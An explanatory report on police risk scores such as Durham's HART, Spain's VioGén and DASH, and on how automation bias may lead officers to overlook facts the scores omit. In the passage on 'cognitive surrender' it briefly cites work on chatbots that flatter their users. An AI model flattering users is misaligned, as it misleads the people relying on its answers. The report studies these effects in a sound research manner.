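# Police risk scores and automation bias: how a score can narrow what officers consider

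## How police risk scores work and what they leave out

A police risk score is a number or level, computed from recorded facts, that estimates how likely a person is to offend or to suffer harm within a set period. Forces use these scores to help decide whom to detain, watch or protect. In England and Spain, an officer makes the final decision and should weigh the score alongside everything else known about the case. Some of those facts never reach the algorithm, such as a neighbouring force's records or a suspect's new job. The worry is that an officer who has a score will stop looking for such facts or give them too little weight.

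### Where the score enters the decision

In England and Wales, a custody officer takes charge of suspects after arrest. At the end of the first period in custody, the officer can take no further action, release the suspect on bail with or without conditions, keep the suspect in custody, prosecute, or arrange an out-of-court disposal, which deals with the offence without a prosecution. According to Urwin's (2016) Cambridge master's thesis, *Algorithmic Forecasting of Offender Dangerousness for Police Custody Officers*, officers usually used a "gravity matrix" to help them decide. The matrix covers the seriousness of the present offence but not the suspect's likely future conduct, which a risk score is supposed to predict.

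An officer who attends a domestic assault must judge how much protection the victim needs and whether to refer the case to specialists. Spanish police must finish their risk assessment before the victim leaves the station, because the risk level determines which protective measures follow. A neighbourhood sergeant has more people to deal with than time allows, and needs some way of choosing among them.

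### HART: a forecast from one force's custody records

Durham Constabulary, in north-east England, developed the Harm Assessment Risk Tool (HART) with statisticians at the University of Cambridge. The developers built it from about 104,000 custody events between 2008 and 2012, according to *Algorithmic risk assessment policing models* (Oswald, Grace and colleagues, 2018). HART is a random forest, a model made up of many decision trees, in this case 509. A decision tree is a chain of questions about recorded facts, such as whether the suspect is under 25 or has more than three earlier offences, and it ends in a rating. Each tree is based on a random selection of cases and predictors, so the trees differ. Each tree's rating counts as one vote.

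The rating with the most votes becomes the forecast. "High" means a new serious offence within 24 months, such as murder, wounding, robbery, or a sexual or firearms offence. "Moderate" means only less serious offending, and "low" means none. The developers treated rating a future serious offender "low" as a worse mistake than rating a harmless person "high". Kent, Fazel and colleagues (2026) explain in *Risk assessment tools in policing contexts* that the developers therefore accepted more overestimates of risk in order to miss fewer future serious offenders.

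Only suspects with a "moderate" forecast were eligible for Checkpoint, a rehabilitation programme that spared people from prosecution if they completed it. *FOI reveals over 12,000 people profiled by flawed Durham police* describes this rule. The article is by Fair Trials, a campaign group that wants such tools banned.

Urwin lists all 34 predictors. Four describe the person and the address: age, gender, the first part of the postcode, and a code for the social make-up of the neighbourhood. Three describe the present arrest. The other 27 count or date earlier offences, custody events and intelligence reports. None of the 34 records employment, housing, drug treatment or family support. The intelligence predictor is only a tally, so 35 reports about shoplifting count the same as 35 about serious violence at home.

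The largest gap was geographical, because HART used only Durham's own systems. It took nothing from other forces, local agencies, or the two national databases that officers can consult, the Police National Computer and the Police National Database. Urwin describes a 32-year-old man living outside the force area whom Durham had arrested for a common assault linked to domestic abuse. A national database held six entries on him from two other forces, for domestic abuse and drugs, but the model had only the present offence to work with. It returned 454 votes for "low", 37 for "moderate" and 18 for "high". Police arrested him on suspicion of rape 87 days later, though they took no further action on that allegation. Urwin thought the missing entries might have moved the forecast to "moderate" but did not expect them to have moved it to "high".

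A single word can also hide how close a forecast was. Another suspect in the thesis received 198 votes for "low", 196 for "moderate" and 115 for "high". An officer who saw only "low" would not have known that it led "moderate" by just two votes. The predictors also did not include the warning markers for mental health and self-harm in the suspect's police records.

The developers expected officers to fill these gaps. Oswald and colleagues write that custody officers "will frequently be aware of other information that overrides the model's predictions". Thompson (2022) reports in *Artificial intelligence 'marginally' better at predicting reoffending* that Durham stopped using HART in September 2020 because of the resources needed to keep refining the model and to meet ethical and legal requirements. Both Fair Trials and Kent and colleagues say it stopped in 2021. By then, according to figures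 that Fair Trials obtained, the force had assessed about 12,200 people a total of 22,265 times.

### VioGén: a weighted questionnaire

Spain's VioGén system, which the Interior Ministry launched in 2007, rates the danger to women who have suffered violence from a partner or former partner. By January 2025 police had made more than 7.1 million assessments with it.

The calculation is much simpler than HART's. An officer fills in a form on the latest assault, the aggressor, the victim and any aggravating circumstances. The 2020 article AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* counts 39 items in one published version, each of which the officer marks as present or absent. Examples include the use of weapons, jealousy, pregnancy and economic dependence. González-Prieto, Brú and colleagues (2021), in *Machine learning for risk assessment in gender-based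 crime*, describe the next step. Each answer *x* has a fixed weight *w*, and the software adds up the products:

*S* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ

Cut-off points then divide the total *S* into five levels: not appreciated, low, medium, high and extreme. The designers chose the cut-offs so that each level would contain the same share of cases as experts had assigned to it in a pilot study. A level therefore shows how a case ranks against others and does not correspond to a stated probability of new violence. At the end of 2020, 49% of the 63,656 active cases were rated "not appreciated", 41% "low", 10% "medium" and fewer than 1% "high" or "extreme".

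A version from March 2019 added a second calculation for lethal violence, which could raise the risk level automatically. The ministry replaced the system with VioGén-2, which took effect on 30 June 2025 under the Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad's *Instrucción 1/2025* (2025) and remains in force. VioGén-2 dropped the "not appreciated" level, leaving four, and uses no machine learning.

A form with a fixed list of items necessarily leaves things out. AlgorithmWatch reports criticism that the form does not cover psychological aspects and that nobody examines the aggressor directly, although the 2004 law behind the system provided for teams with psychologists and forensic doctors to do so. Risk to children was another gap. In February 2018 a woman in Castellón reported her husband's threats, which she had recorded on her phone, and told police that he had slapped their six-year-old and smashed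 the younger child's buggy. The police report rated the risk "low". A judge, relying partly on that estimate, refused to bar him from seeing the children, and seven months later he killed both of them. Her lawyer says that the forms did not take proper account of children until after this case. The case alone cannot settle whether the form or its handling was at fault, but it shows that a risk level can influence people, such as judges, who never saw the answers behind it.

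The form also depends on what the officer can find out. A Spanish judicial official recalled a woman who reported her husband only for taking her car keys because she was too frightened to say more. He killed her the next day. The 2025 protocol tells officers to check their information with the victim, the aggressor, witnesses and relatives where they can, and to mark as few items as possible "not known".

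### A reoffending estimate multiplied by harm

In *Algorithmic policing*, Marciniak (2022) studied an unnamed, mid-sized English force that scores every suspect and convicted offender in its database. One half of the score estimates the risk of reoffending, using a single decision tree that the force trained on two years of data about prolific offenders. The tree's inputs are the time since the last offence, the number of offences, and the average gap between them, all within the past two years and broken down by type of offence.

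The other half measures harm. Each type of crime has a value, for instance 100 for murder and 40 for burglary, and the software adds these values over the person's whole career. It then multiplies the two halves:

score = risk of reoffending × total harm

An officer might not guess from a score how the arithmetic produced it. Three burglaries come to 120 points of harm and one murder to 100. If the tree put the burglar's risk at 0.5 and the murderer's at 0.1 (figures chosen only for illustration), their scores would be 60 and 10. Old offences never leave the harm total, so a person can score high because of offences committed long ago. Officers can check for this because the screen shows the harm total, the risk estimate, a measure of how recent the harm is, and a link to the case files.

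According to Marciniak's 2022 account, the force had used the score continuously since 2016, and interviewees knew of gaps in it. The score does not fully count offences outside the force's area, because the records are incomplete. It also barely registers people with no record. A detective described a woman who received increasingly threatening items by post and was then stabbed, in a case that moved fast and involved no earlier offence that could have alerted anyone. A neighbourhood sergeant said persistent low-level drug offending in the town centre mattered a great deal to residents but had little effect on the score. The same sergeant described an observation of a kind that crime records do not contain: someone who slept in a doorway was trying to fill in housing forms there, which the sergeant took as a sign that the person might now accept help.

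### DASH and structured professional judgement

British police have long assessed domestic abuse using DASH (Domestic Abuse, Stalking and Honour Based Violence), a checklist of 27 questions that an officer goes through with the victim. The officer uses the answers to grade the case as standard, medium or high risk without applying a formula, so DASH produces no risk score in the strict sense.

Risk assessment methods differ mainly in whether a mathematical model or a person sets the risk level. An actuarial method uses only the model, according to the College of Policing's *Risk identification and assessment*, the official guidance for officers in England and Wales. The College regards this method as more accurate than an assessor's unaided opinion, but inflexible and "blind to specific contexts". In structured professional judgement, a checklist guides the assessor, who then sets the level.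 This lets the assessor account for unusual cases, but ratings vary more between officers.

HART, VioGén and the English force's score fall between purely actuarial methods and checklists. The software calculates a result first, and a person may then depart from it. The Spanish instruction calls this arrangement "semi-actuarial". Over-reliance is mainly a concern with these tools because they give the officer a computed result, which a checklist does not, and still leave the officer a decision, which a purely actuarial method does not.

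Kent and colleagues note that DASH was meant to structure a conversation, but in practice its grades determine who gets help. High-risk cases go to a multi-agency conference, while standard and medium cases typically receive little or no specialist follow-up. They also describe the Active Risk Management System, which all 43 forces in England and Wales use to assess registered sex offenders. It combines an actuarial score with the officer's view of six risk factors and five protective factors, such as steady work and a commitment to stop offending. HART had no equivalent set of protective factors.

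DASH can also miss information, because a victim may not know about her partner's convictions elsewhere or may be afraid to describe them. The College therefore requires officers to check national and local databases and consider the history of the relationship, whatever the questionnaire's result. The College now wants first responders to use a newer form, the domestic abuse risk assessment (DARA), and forces should either have adopted it or be doing so. Specialist officers still use DASH for the second assessment, and most partner agencies still use it too.

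### Terms for what can go wrong

An *override* is an officer's recorded decision to set a different risk level from the algorithm's. For example, a Spanish officer might move a case from "low" to "medium" after a neighbour describes new threats. In the version of VioGén that ran until 2024, officers could raise the level but not lower it, according to a poster by Martinez, Garcia and colleagues. The 2025 instruction refers more broadly to modifying the result.

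A sergeant with forty names may sensibly use risk scores as a *shortcut*, opening the files in order of score instead of looking for or weighing other information. *Automation bias* is the tendency to use an automated output in this way when the case calls for a careful search. It leads to two kinds of error. If a custody officer sees the forecast "low" for the man with six entries on the national database and never opens the database, the officer makes an *omission error*, missing a problem because the system did not flag it. If the officer reads about the earlier abuse in the database but still treats the man as low risk because of the forecast, that is a *commission error*, which means following the output despite available information that showed it to be wrong. The two errors need different remedies because only the first officer lacked the facts.

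*Confirmation bias* is the tendency to accept what fits an existing belief and discount the rest. When Durham still hid the forecasts from custody officers, Urwin thought officers might use a forecast when it matched their preconceptions and ignore it when it did not. An officer convinced that a suspect is dangerous would then cite a "high" forecast and dismiss a "low" one. Such an officer might override the algorithm often and still neglect facts it does not consider, so frequent disagreement does not prove careful thought.

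### The concern as Babuta and Oswald put it

In 2019 Babuta and Oswald described the risk of over-reliance on algorithms in terms that British debate has mostly followed. Their paper, *Data Analytics and Algorithmic Bias in Policing*, was written for the Royal United Services Institute, a London think tank, as part of a government-commissioned review. They argued that forces should pay due regard to an algorithm's output without making officers so reliant on it that they "disregard other relevant factors". They warned in particular that mitigating and protective facts could be overlooked. If an algorithm uses only data that point towards risk, officers may be more inclined to detain someone after arrest, because nothing in the output prompts them to consider reasons for release.

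A low score can also mislead readers, who may take "low risk" to mean that a person needs no further attention, even when that person has needs that will lead to trouble again if nobody meets them. Spain's ministry has since acknowledged a similar problem. One reason it gave for abolishing "not appreciated" was that the label suggested no risk, yet assaults, some of them serious, later occurred in cases that had been given it.

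Babuta and Oswald drew on interviews with 13 people from law enforcement and five academic and legal experts, and on two round tables. That is enough to identify a plausible risk but not to measure how often it occurs, and the police interviewees disagreed about it. One spoke of the output getting "into the head" of the officer. Another said that officers often disagreed with the algorithm, that this was welcome, and that the time to worry would be when they stopped challenging it. A third doubted that the officer's own view deserved so much protection, since "professional judgement might just be another word for bias".

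## Ways a score can change which facts are considered

A risk score can distort an officer's use of other facts in four ways. The officer may look for fewer facts, give a fact too little weight after finding it, count a fact twice because the score already includes it, or let the risk level settle a legal question about what is necessary and fair. The acceptance rate, the share of cases in which officers leave the algorithm's level unchanged, does not show which of these happened, because an officer who checked everything and agreed is counted the same as one who accepted the level without checking anything.

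### Four routes and the behaviour that would reveal them

Imagine an officer dealing with a report of domestic abuse. The software puts the risk of new violence at 5%. That morning the suspect sent the victim a threatening message, which nobody has entered in the system.

An officer may see a low score, assume the case is simple and never ask to look at the victim's phone. If officers made this kind of omission error, those with a score would open fewer databases, ask the victim fewer questions and finish sooner than those without one. The clearest sign would be fewer enquiries after low scores but not after high ones. A drop after both might only mean that officers had stopped rereading records the software had already processed.

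Alternatively, the officer may read the message, note it in the file and still treat the case as a 5% risk. A log of searches would not reveal this commission error, because the officer did search. A researcher could detect it by giving officers case files that differ only in whether they mention the threat, showing half of them the score, and comparing how strongly the threat affects each group's ratings. The test works only if the algorithm did not use the threat to calculate the score. If it did, officers who see the score ought to react less to the threat.

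Double counting is easy to mistake for independent judgement because it moves the officer away from the score. If the form has an item for threats and the officer has ticked it, the 5% already reflects the message, so an officer who raises the level because of the message counts it twice. The first sign of this would be in the written reasons for an override. In Spain, an officer who raises a VioGén rating because the aggressor used a weapon is citing a fact the form already covers. That alone does not prove a mistake, because the form records only that he used a weapon, and the officer may know how he used it.

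An officer may also weigh every fact about risk correctly and still answer the wrong question. A custody officer deciding whether to keep a suspect in a cell must consider how likely a new offence is, whether detention is necessary, whether bail with conditions would be enough, and whether detention is fair to this person. Two suspects may have the same score even though one is the only carer for a disabled parent. If an officer's decisions follow the score and never respond to facts of that kind, and the written reasons mention only the risk level, the officer has probably assessed risk instead of answering the legal question of whether to detain. Babuta and Oswald warn that an algorithm that restricts an officer's discretion in this way could make the decision unfair, or automated in practice.

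### When ignoring a fact costs nothing

Leaving a fact out is sometimes harmless. Take all the cases with the same score and divide them by whether the fact is present. If new violence follows equally often in both groups, the fact adds nothing to the forecast, and an officer who skips it loses no accuracy. In symbols, with *Y* for new violence, *S* for the score, *F* for the fact and the vertical bar for "given":

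P(*Y* | *S*, *F*) = P(*Y* | *S*)

When the two sides differ, a likelihood ratio measures how much the fact matters. It compares how common the fact is in cases that end in violence with how common it is in cases that do not, among cases with the same score. Suppose that threats like the morning's message appear in 30% of the cases that end in violence and in 5% of the others. The likelihood ratio is then 6. To use it, the officer turns the 5% risk into odds, multiplies by 6 and converts the result back:

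0.05 ÷ 0.95 = 0.053

0.053 × 6 = 0.316

0.316 ÷ 1.316 = 0.24

The message raises the risk from 5% to 24%. Of 2,000 cases with a 5% score, 100 end in violence and 1,900 do not. Threats appear in 30 of the 100 and in 95 of the 1,900, so 30 of the 125 cases with a threat end in violence. An officer who never saw the message would put the risk at about a fifth of its true level.

If the threat was already an input, the risk stays at 5%, and an officer who multiplies the odds by 6 again reaches 24% by mistake. Many facts are only partly captured by the inputs. For example, the form might record earlier threats, which make a new one less surprising, so the new message multiplies the odds by only 1.5 and raises the risk to 7.3%. Disregarding the message can therefore be correct or a serious error, depending on the algorithm's inputs, and an officer who does not know what they are cannot tell which.

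Researchers also need to compare changes in odds, so that they don't mistake a smaller change in percentage points for neglect of a fact. If a threat has a likelihood ratio of 6, it raises a 5% risk by 19 percentage points, to 24%, but a 20% risk by 40 points, to 60%. So if a score lowers an officer's estimate from 20% to 5%, the threat will then raise that estimate by fewer points, even if the officer weighs the threat correctly.

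A fact can also be informative without changing what the officer should do. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, use the standard rule that one should act when the odds exceed the harm of a false alarm divided by the harm of a miss. If failing to protect a victim is ten times as bad as protecting one needlessly, the threshold is odds of 0.1. The threat with a ratio of 6 brings the odds to 0.316 and the one with a ratio of 1.5 brings them to 0.079, so only the first justifies action. The officer cannot know which kind of fact a search will turn up, so whether the shortcut is reasonable depends on what such searches usually find and how much time and effort they take. Opening a national database takes far less time than interviewing the neighbours, so skipping it is much harder to justify.

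No police force can work out a likelihood ratio for everything an officer might notice. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) describes a test that doesn't require listing those facts. The test pairs cases whose recorded inputs are nearly identical, swaps the experts' judgements at random within the pairs, and repeats this many times. If the real judgements fit the outcomes clearly better than the swapped ones, the experts must have used something beyond the recorded inputs. The paper applies the test to emergency doctors deciding whether to admit patients with acute gastrointestinal bleeding. A risk score with nine inputs was arguably more accurate than the doctors, but their decisions still contained information that the score lacked.

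Police decisions complicate the test because they change the outcome. If an officer notices the threat and protects the victim, and no violence follows, the records make the officer's concern look mistaken. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025), a study of college advising, adapts the test from predictions to actions. It checks whether advisers' actions are related to students' later results when the administrative data are held constant. Skilled targeting requires such a relation, but the relation doesn't prove skill, because the actions can themselves affect the results.

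There is good evidence that experts count the same information twice when they combine an algorithm's prediction with their own judgment. Agarwal and colleagues asked 227 radiologists to assess chest X-rays with and without an algorithm's predictions, which were more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. The predictions did not improve the radiologists' average performance, because they helped when the algorithm was confident but did harm when it was uncertain. In the model that best fits the results, the radiologists treated the prediction and their own reading as independent evidence, although both came from the same X-ray. They also gave the prediction too little weight, which is the opposite of automation bias. The patient's clinical history, which the algorithm did not have, did improve their assessments.

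In *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) work out mathematically when the harm from double counting outweighs the benefit of advice. The answer depends on overlap, the share of the algorithm's information that the person already has. With little overlap, people gain from the advice even if they double count. With moderate overlap, a weak algorithm makes their decisions worse and only a strong one improves them. With high overlap, it is never best to show a person the advice, and either the person or the algorithm should decide alone. These results come from a model, and nobody has measured the overlap for a police score. It could be large where officers read the same custody records as the software.

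### The case for relying on the score

Even when a person and an algorithm have the same facts, the algorithm may combine them better. The psychologist Paul Meehl argued this in a 1954 book, when about 20 studies had compared statistical predictions with those of clinicians. By 1996 there were 136, and no more than 5% of them favoured the clinicians, according to a preface from that year quoted in Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. Babuta and Oswald note that the pattern extends to offender risk assessment, though the reviews they cite compared statistical methods with unstructured judgement under controlled conditions.

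Until an officer learns something that sets a suspect apart, the rate among similar people is the best guide available. The psychologist Gordon Allport objected in 1942 to applying group figures to individuals. He argued that if 80% of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, a particular one does not therefore have an 80% chance of doing so, because that person is certain either to reoffend or not to, and anyone who knew all the causes could say which. But no officer knows all the causes. Babuta and Oswald raise the more practical objection that any single forecast is very uncertain, and that forecasts tend to be least accurate for rare events, which include the killings that police most want to prevent.

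HART's developers also argued that the tool was more consistent, because each officer develops personal rules and gives different weight to the same facts, while HART applied one set of rules to everyone. Thompson quotes Geoffrey Barnes, who oversaw the research on the tool, as saying that a custody officer would need decades to see as many cases as the model was built on. In a comparison of people who entered custody between September 2016 and October 2017, HART rated "high" 89.8% of those who returned for a serious offence within two years, while custody officers rated 81.2% of them "high". HART's "low" forecasts were right 78.8% of the time and the officers' 66.5%. Across all three levels, though, HART was right in 53.8% of cases and the officers in 52.2%.

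That last difference is small, and the first partly reflects the developers' choice to err towards high forecasts. Consistency can also repeat a mistake across cases. HART lacked other forces' records for every suspect, whereas an officer who forgets to check them misses them once. Barnes wanted the forecasts to support officers' judgement rather than replace it, and to challenge officers when they disagreed with the forecast.

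In a standard example used by Meehl's followers, a model may predict accurately who will go to the cinema, but anyone who hears that a person has just broken a leg should set the prediction aside. However, clinicians left to themselves "apparently identify too many 'exceptions'", according to a 1989 article by Dawes, Faust and Meehl quoted on the website CogSci Summaries. With the weights assumed earlier for each kind of error, a fact must have a likelihood ratio of about 2 to justify departing from a 5% score. This morning's threat easily meets that threshold, but a suspect's surly manner, with a ratio of perhaps 1.2, does not. An officer who overrides the score for both may do worse overall than one who never overrides it.

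This is a good argument for requiring strong reasons before an override, but officers still have to check for exceptional facts, such as a broken leg, to find them. As Snow (2021) observes in *From satisficing to artificing*, most of the research compared a person alone with a formula alone, so it provides little evidence about a person who has both. In Spain, the officer's judgment and the formula are hard to separate anyway, because the officer supplies VioGén's answers.

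A better forecast also doesn't settle what to do. Officers could correctly estimate a risk of 24% and still not know whether an arrest, bail conditions or a place in a refuge would reduce the danger most. The English sergeant who saw a rough sleeper filling in housing forms learned little about that person's risk of offending, but something useful about when to offer help. The research since Meehl justifies using a score as the starting estimate of risk, but it doesn't justify ignoring facts about necessity, fairness or what would help.

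### "Cognitive surrender" in policing

In *AI Agnotology, Cognitive Surrender, and Policing Accountability*, an essay in the online edition of the Stanford Law Review, law professor Vagle (2026) treats deference as much more dangerous. Vagle argues that AI tools give police a single authoritative answer while hiding how they reached it, and that officers come to prefer this answer to their own judgement. When the answer is wrong, the police can blame the tool, which becomes an "accountability sink".

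The essay's main example is Angela Lipps, whom police arrested at her home in Tennessee in July 2025 for bank fraud in North Dakota, a state she had never visited. Facial recognition software had identified her as a match. She had proof that she was in Tennessee at the time of the fraud, but she remained in jail until a judge dismissed the charges on 24 December. If investigators skipped basic checks because of the match, this was an omission error, but Vagle acknowledges that it is unclear how much they did to corroborate it.

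The essay also cites press reports of other wrongful arrests, research on airline pilots, and work on chatbots that flatter their users. None of this evidence comes from officers using risk scores. Wrongful arrests come to light because the match was wrong, and there is no count of the matches that officers checked and rejected. Risk scores also differ from facial recognition matches because an alibi can disprove a match, while no fact available on the day can disprove a 5% risk. Unlike a chatbot, VioGén converts a form into a risk level without any conversation that might persuade an officer.

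Vagle takes the term "cognitive surrender" from Shaw and Nave's *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026), where it means adopting an AI system's answer with minimal scrutiny. Shaw and Nave distinguish it from offloading, in which a person hands over a defined task, such as a calculation, and keeps thinking about the problem. Across their three main experiments and a small online replication, 1,372 people tried to solve seven puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. Most could consult a chatbot that the researchers had set to give the right answer on some puzzles and the tempting wrong one on others.

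In the first experiment, people without the chatbot solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with access solved 71.0% when it was set to answer correctly and 31.5% when it was set to answer incorrectly. People who consulted it followed its wrong answers about 80% of the time. They consulted it on about half of the puzzles, so they adopted its wrong answer in roughly 42% of the cases where it would have given one. Access also raised people's average confidence in their answers from 65% to 77%, although about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong.

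These results show that people readily accept answers they could have checked, but the findings apply poorly to risk scores. Participants could work out the correct answer to each puzzle alone, with no further facts to find. An officer cannot work out the true risk by thinking harder, and the concern is that a score may keep the officer from considering further facts. Shaw and Nave also write that deferring to a statistically superior system may be "adaptive or even optimal", giving risk assessment as an example.

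### Workload, time pressure and blame

Officers may also take the shortcut for more ordinary reasons, such as lack of time. In 1947 the economist Herbert Simon argued that administrators "satisfice": they examine the facts they can reach in the time they have and settle for a decision that is good enough. Snow applies this idea to public officials who use algorithms. A score suits such a decision-maker because it is quick to read, while every further enquiry takes time from another case. According to the review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), people become complacent about automation when they have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for their attention. A custody officer with a full cell block is in a similar position. However, Snow interviewed 13 practitioners in children's services, where time is also short, and found that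 they rarely deferred to the algorithm, although five of them were not yet using the tool in question.

Time pressure did not make people rely more on a chatbot in Shaw and Nave's second experiment. Participants who had only 30 seconds for each puzzle solved fewer puzzles than those with unlimited time. But they consulted the chatbot on 50% of the puzzles, compared with 54% for the other group, and followed its wrong answers 72% of the time, compared with 75%. Time pressure might still matter more in a police station, where it can stop an officer from making a phone call or opening a second database.

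Slow feedback probably makes the shortcut harder to unlearn. In the third experiment, participants who earned money for correct answers and immediately learned whether they were right rejected 42% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20% in the control group. The design does not show whether the money or the feedback made the difference. A Durham officer would have had to wait up to two years to find out whether a HART forecast was correct.

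Fear of blame and workload should affect officers' overrides differently. If an assault follows, an officer who lowered a "high" rating has left a record of overruling the system, while one who kept a "low" rating can say they followed the algorithm. Raising a rating carries little personal risk. An officer who worries about blame would tend to keep high ratings and raise some low ones. An overworked officer would be more inclined to leave low ratings alone, because each increase brings more work. Police records and officers' own accounts can help show which pressure is affecting decisions.

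## What officers weigh when they judge risk themselves

To judge whether a score narrows an officer's thinking, we need to know what the officer would have considered without it. British domestic abuse cases provide fairly good evidence of this, because officers there have long graded cases with the DASH checklist and no algorithm. They focus on a few facts, mostly about physical violence, and what gets recorded depends a good deal on which officer fills in the form.

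### The factors officers call essential

In early 2015 Robinson, Pinchevsky and Guthrie (2016), in *A small constellation*, surveyed 720 patrol officers and sergeants in one British and one American force. The officers rated 20 risk factors by their importance for judging the future danger to a victim, and then picked the five they considered essential. The ratings barely separated the factors, since at least half of the officers called 16 of the 20 "very" or "extremely" important. The forced choice was more revealing:

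| Factor | Very or extremely important | Among the five essential |
|---|---|---|
| Using or threatening to use a weapon | 96% | 67% |
| Strangulation | 96% | 64% |
| Escalation of abuse | 91% | 53% |
| Assault resulting in injury | 92% | 51% |
| Threats to kill | 88% | 43% |
| Sexual assault | 93% | 32% |
| Jealous or controlling behaviour | 75% | 29% |
| Drug or alcohol abuse | 76% | 19% |
| Victim's level of fear | 68% | 13% |
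| Separation | 48% | 8% |

In both forces, weapons, strangulation, injury and escalation were among the five factors officers chose most often. The widest gap in percentage points was over the victim's fear, which 27% of the British officers and 7% of the Americans chose.

The British officers who took part may not be typical, because they were only 11% of those invited, compared with 50% in the American force. To make the list of factors, the researchers merged DASH with an 11-question American form and dropped three DASH questions: whether the victim feels isolated, whether the abuser has hurt the children, and whether he has hurt anyone else. The list included only risk factors from the two forms, so officers could not choose a fact that points towards safety, or one that neither form covers.

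Some officers raised such facts anyway in the space for comments. One British officer wrote that a threat to kill means less from someone incapable of carrying it out, and that a victim with family support may feel less threatened than an isolated one. Eight of the 56 who commented mentioned whether the victim would support a prosecution, which DASH does not ask. Sixteen wrote that a factor's importance depends on the other circumstances of the case.

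### The same form, different answers

Myhill, Hohl and Johnson (2023), in *The 'officer effect' in risk assessment for domestic abuse*, examined how much the answers on a DASH form depend on the officer who completes it. They analysed all 118,512 forms that about 3,000 officers in one English force completed between March 2018 and April 2021. Their multilevel model groups the forms by officer. For each question, it describes the chance that officer *j* records a "yes" on form *i*:

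logit Pr(*yᵢⱼ* = 1) = *β*₀ + *uⱼ*

*β*₀ is the general tendency to record "yes", and *uⱼ* is how far one officer departs from it. The intraclass correlation is the variance of *uⱼ* as a share of the total variance in the answers. It would be 0 if the officer made no difference and 1 if the officer explained all the variation.

Of the 27 questions, the one about injury in the present incident had the smallest share of variation in answers due to the officer, at 0.07. The share was 0.08 for pregnancy or a recent birth, and it was highest for whether the abuser had hurt anyone else (0.32) and for sexual abuse (0.29). For the total number of "yes" answers, it was 0.17. Interviewers in ordinary surveys usually account for only 0.015 to 0.032.

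Myhill and colleagues conclude that the effect is strongest for controlling and coercive behaviour, but their figures support this only loosely. The effect was 0.22 for isolation from family and friends, while the direct question about control and jealousy came to 0.17, no higher than the total. The officer seems to matter least when the answer is visible, like a cut lip, or easy to give, and most when the victim must report on the abuser's past or trust the officer enough to disclose something painful, like sexual coercion. Later questions also tended to show larger effects, as one would expect if some officers hurried or stopped before the end.

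The model includes no details of the cases, so some of the variation may arise because officers work in different areas and see different kinds of abuse. But these differences cannot easily explain the whole pattern, since they should affect injuries too.

Observation supports the idea that officers shape the answers. Researchers spent about 580 hours with officers in six other forces over roughly a decade. When one victim said that her partner "always had to get his way" and that she complied to keep the peace, the officer recorded "no" for control. The same officer recorded "no" for strangulation after the victim described her partner gripping and squeezing her throat. Another officer asked, "he doesn't control you, does he?" A third admitted completing forms without asking the victim the questions, and trying to make the result look low-risk to prove that the incident was not really domestic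 abuse.

Some of the problems came from the form's wording. One DASH question is whether the abuser "constantly" follows or harasses the victim. One woman answered no because it was not constant, although her former partner had waited outside a friend's house. Officers also sometimes had good reasons to skip questions, as with an elderly woman with dementia whose son seemed to be having a psychotic episode. Myhill and colleagues also saw officers complete thorough assessments but deliberately focused on poor practice, so their examples can't be used to estimate how common poor practice is.

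### Narrowing before any score exists

An officer can therefore leave out relevant facts before the software calculates a score. Suppose a form like VioGén's gives 3 points for controlling behaviour and rates a case "medium" from 10 points (figures invented for illustration). If a case should score 11 points, including those 3, but the officer never asks about control and records "no", the total falls to 8 and the software returns "low". If the officer then leaves that rating unchanged, they appear in the statistics as having accepted the algorithm's judgement, even though their own omission produced the low rating.

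Recording an unasked question as "no" is particularly risky. Myhill and colleagues cite unpublished work by one of them in which forms with mostly missing or withheld answers were more like forms with many "yes" answers than forms where victims had actually answered "no". Victims in serious danger may be the ones who decline to answer.

A checklist can also start to work like a score. Some forces treated 14 "yes" answers as the threshold for high risk, although the national guidance said that DASH had no cut-off scores. The average form in the English force had 4.4 "yes" answers. Officers the researchers observed seemed less comfortable choosing a grade when the tally fell short of the threshold, so numbers were already influencing professional judgement before forces used algorithms.

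### How well officers' grades predicted later harm

Officers' unaided grades were inaccurate in most studies, so a score that displaced their reasoning would do less damage than if those grades were accurate. Forces also disagreed about what counted as high risk. In 2014, some gave that grade to fewer than 10% of their domestic abuse cases and others to 80%, according to a summary by the Becker Friedman Institute, a research centre at the University of Chicago.

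*Predicting Domestic Abuse (Fairly) and Police Risk Assessment* (Turner, Brown and Medina-Ariza, 2022) covers about 84,000 pairs of abusers and victims known to a large British metropolitan force. About 60,000 pairs were partners or former partners, and the rest were mostly other relatives. The researchers took one incident from each pair and checked whether police recorded a serious violent or sexual offence against the victim within a year. Police had recorded one for 3.6% of the current or former partners and 1.1% of the other pairs.

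The usual measure of such forecasts is the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen victim who later suffered serious harm had a higher rating than one who did not. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. Officers' grades scored 0.567 for partners and 0.551 for other relatives. A statistical model using police records, census data and the DASH answers scored 0.748 and 0.763, and removing all DASH data lowered those figures by less than 0.001. The strongest predictor was how recently the abuser had last been involved in a domestic abuse incident.

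The researchers also set the model to label the same share of partner cases "high" as the officers had, about 4.2%. The model gave that label to 19.1% of the victims who later suffered serious harm, and the officers gave it to 3.7%. So officers were no more likely to grade these victims "high" than anyone else. The model still missed four in five of these victims, and it could not predict coercive control because its outcome measure covered only violent and sexual crimes.

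Results from Greater Manchester are similar. *Comparing Conventional and Machine-Learning Approaches to Risk Assessment in Domestic Abuse Cases* (Grogger, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) found that models based on two years of criminal history predicted violence better than models based on DASH, and that adding the DASH answers helped little. *An Assessment of Risk Assessment in Cases of Domestic Abuse* (Grogger, 2024), a later presentation covering about 154,000 incidents between men and women in relationships, put the AUC of officers' grades at 0.515. Models reached up to 0.60 with the DASH answers and up to 0.64 with police records. Of the cases that led to serious violence or a sexual offence within a year, officers had not graded 88.8% as "high", while the best model missed 24%.

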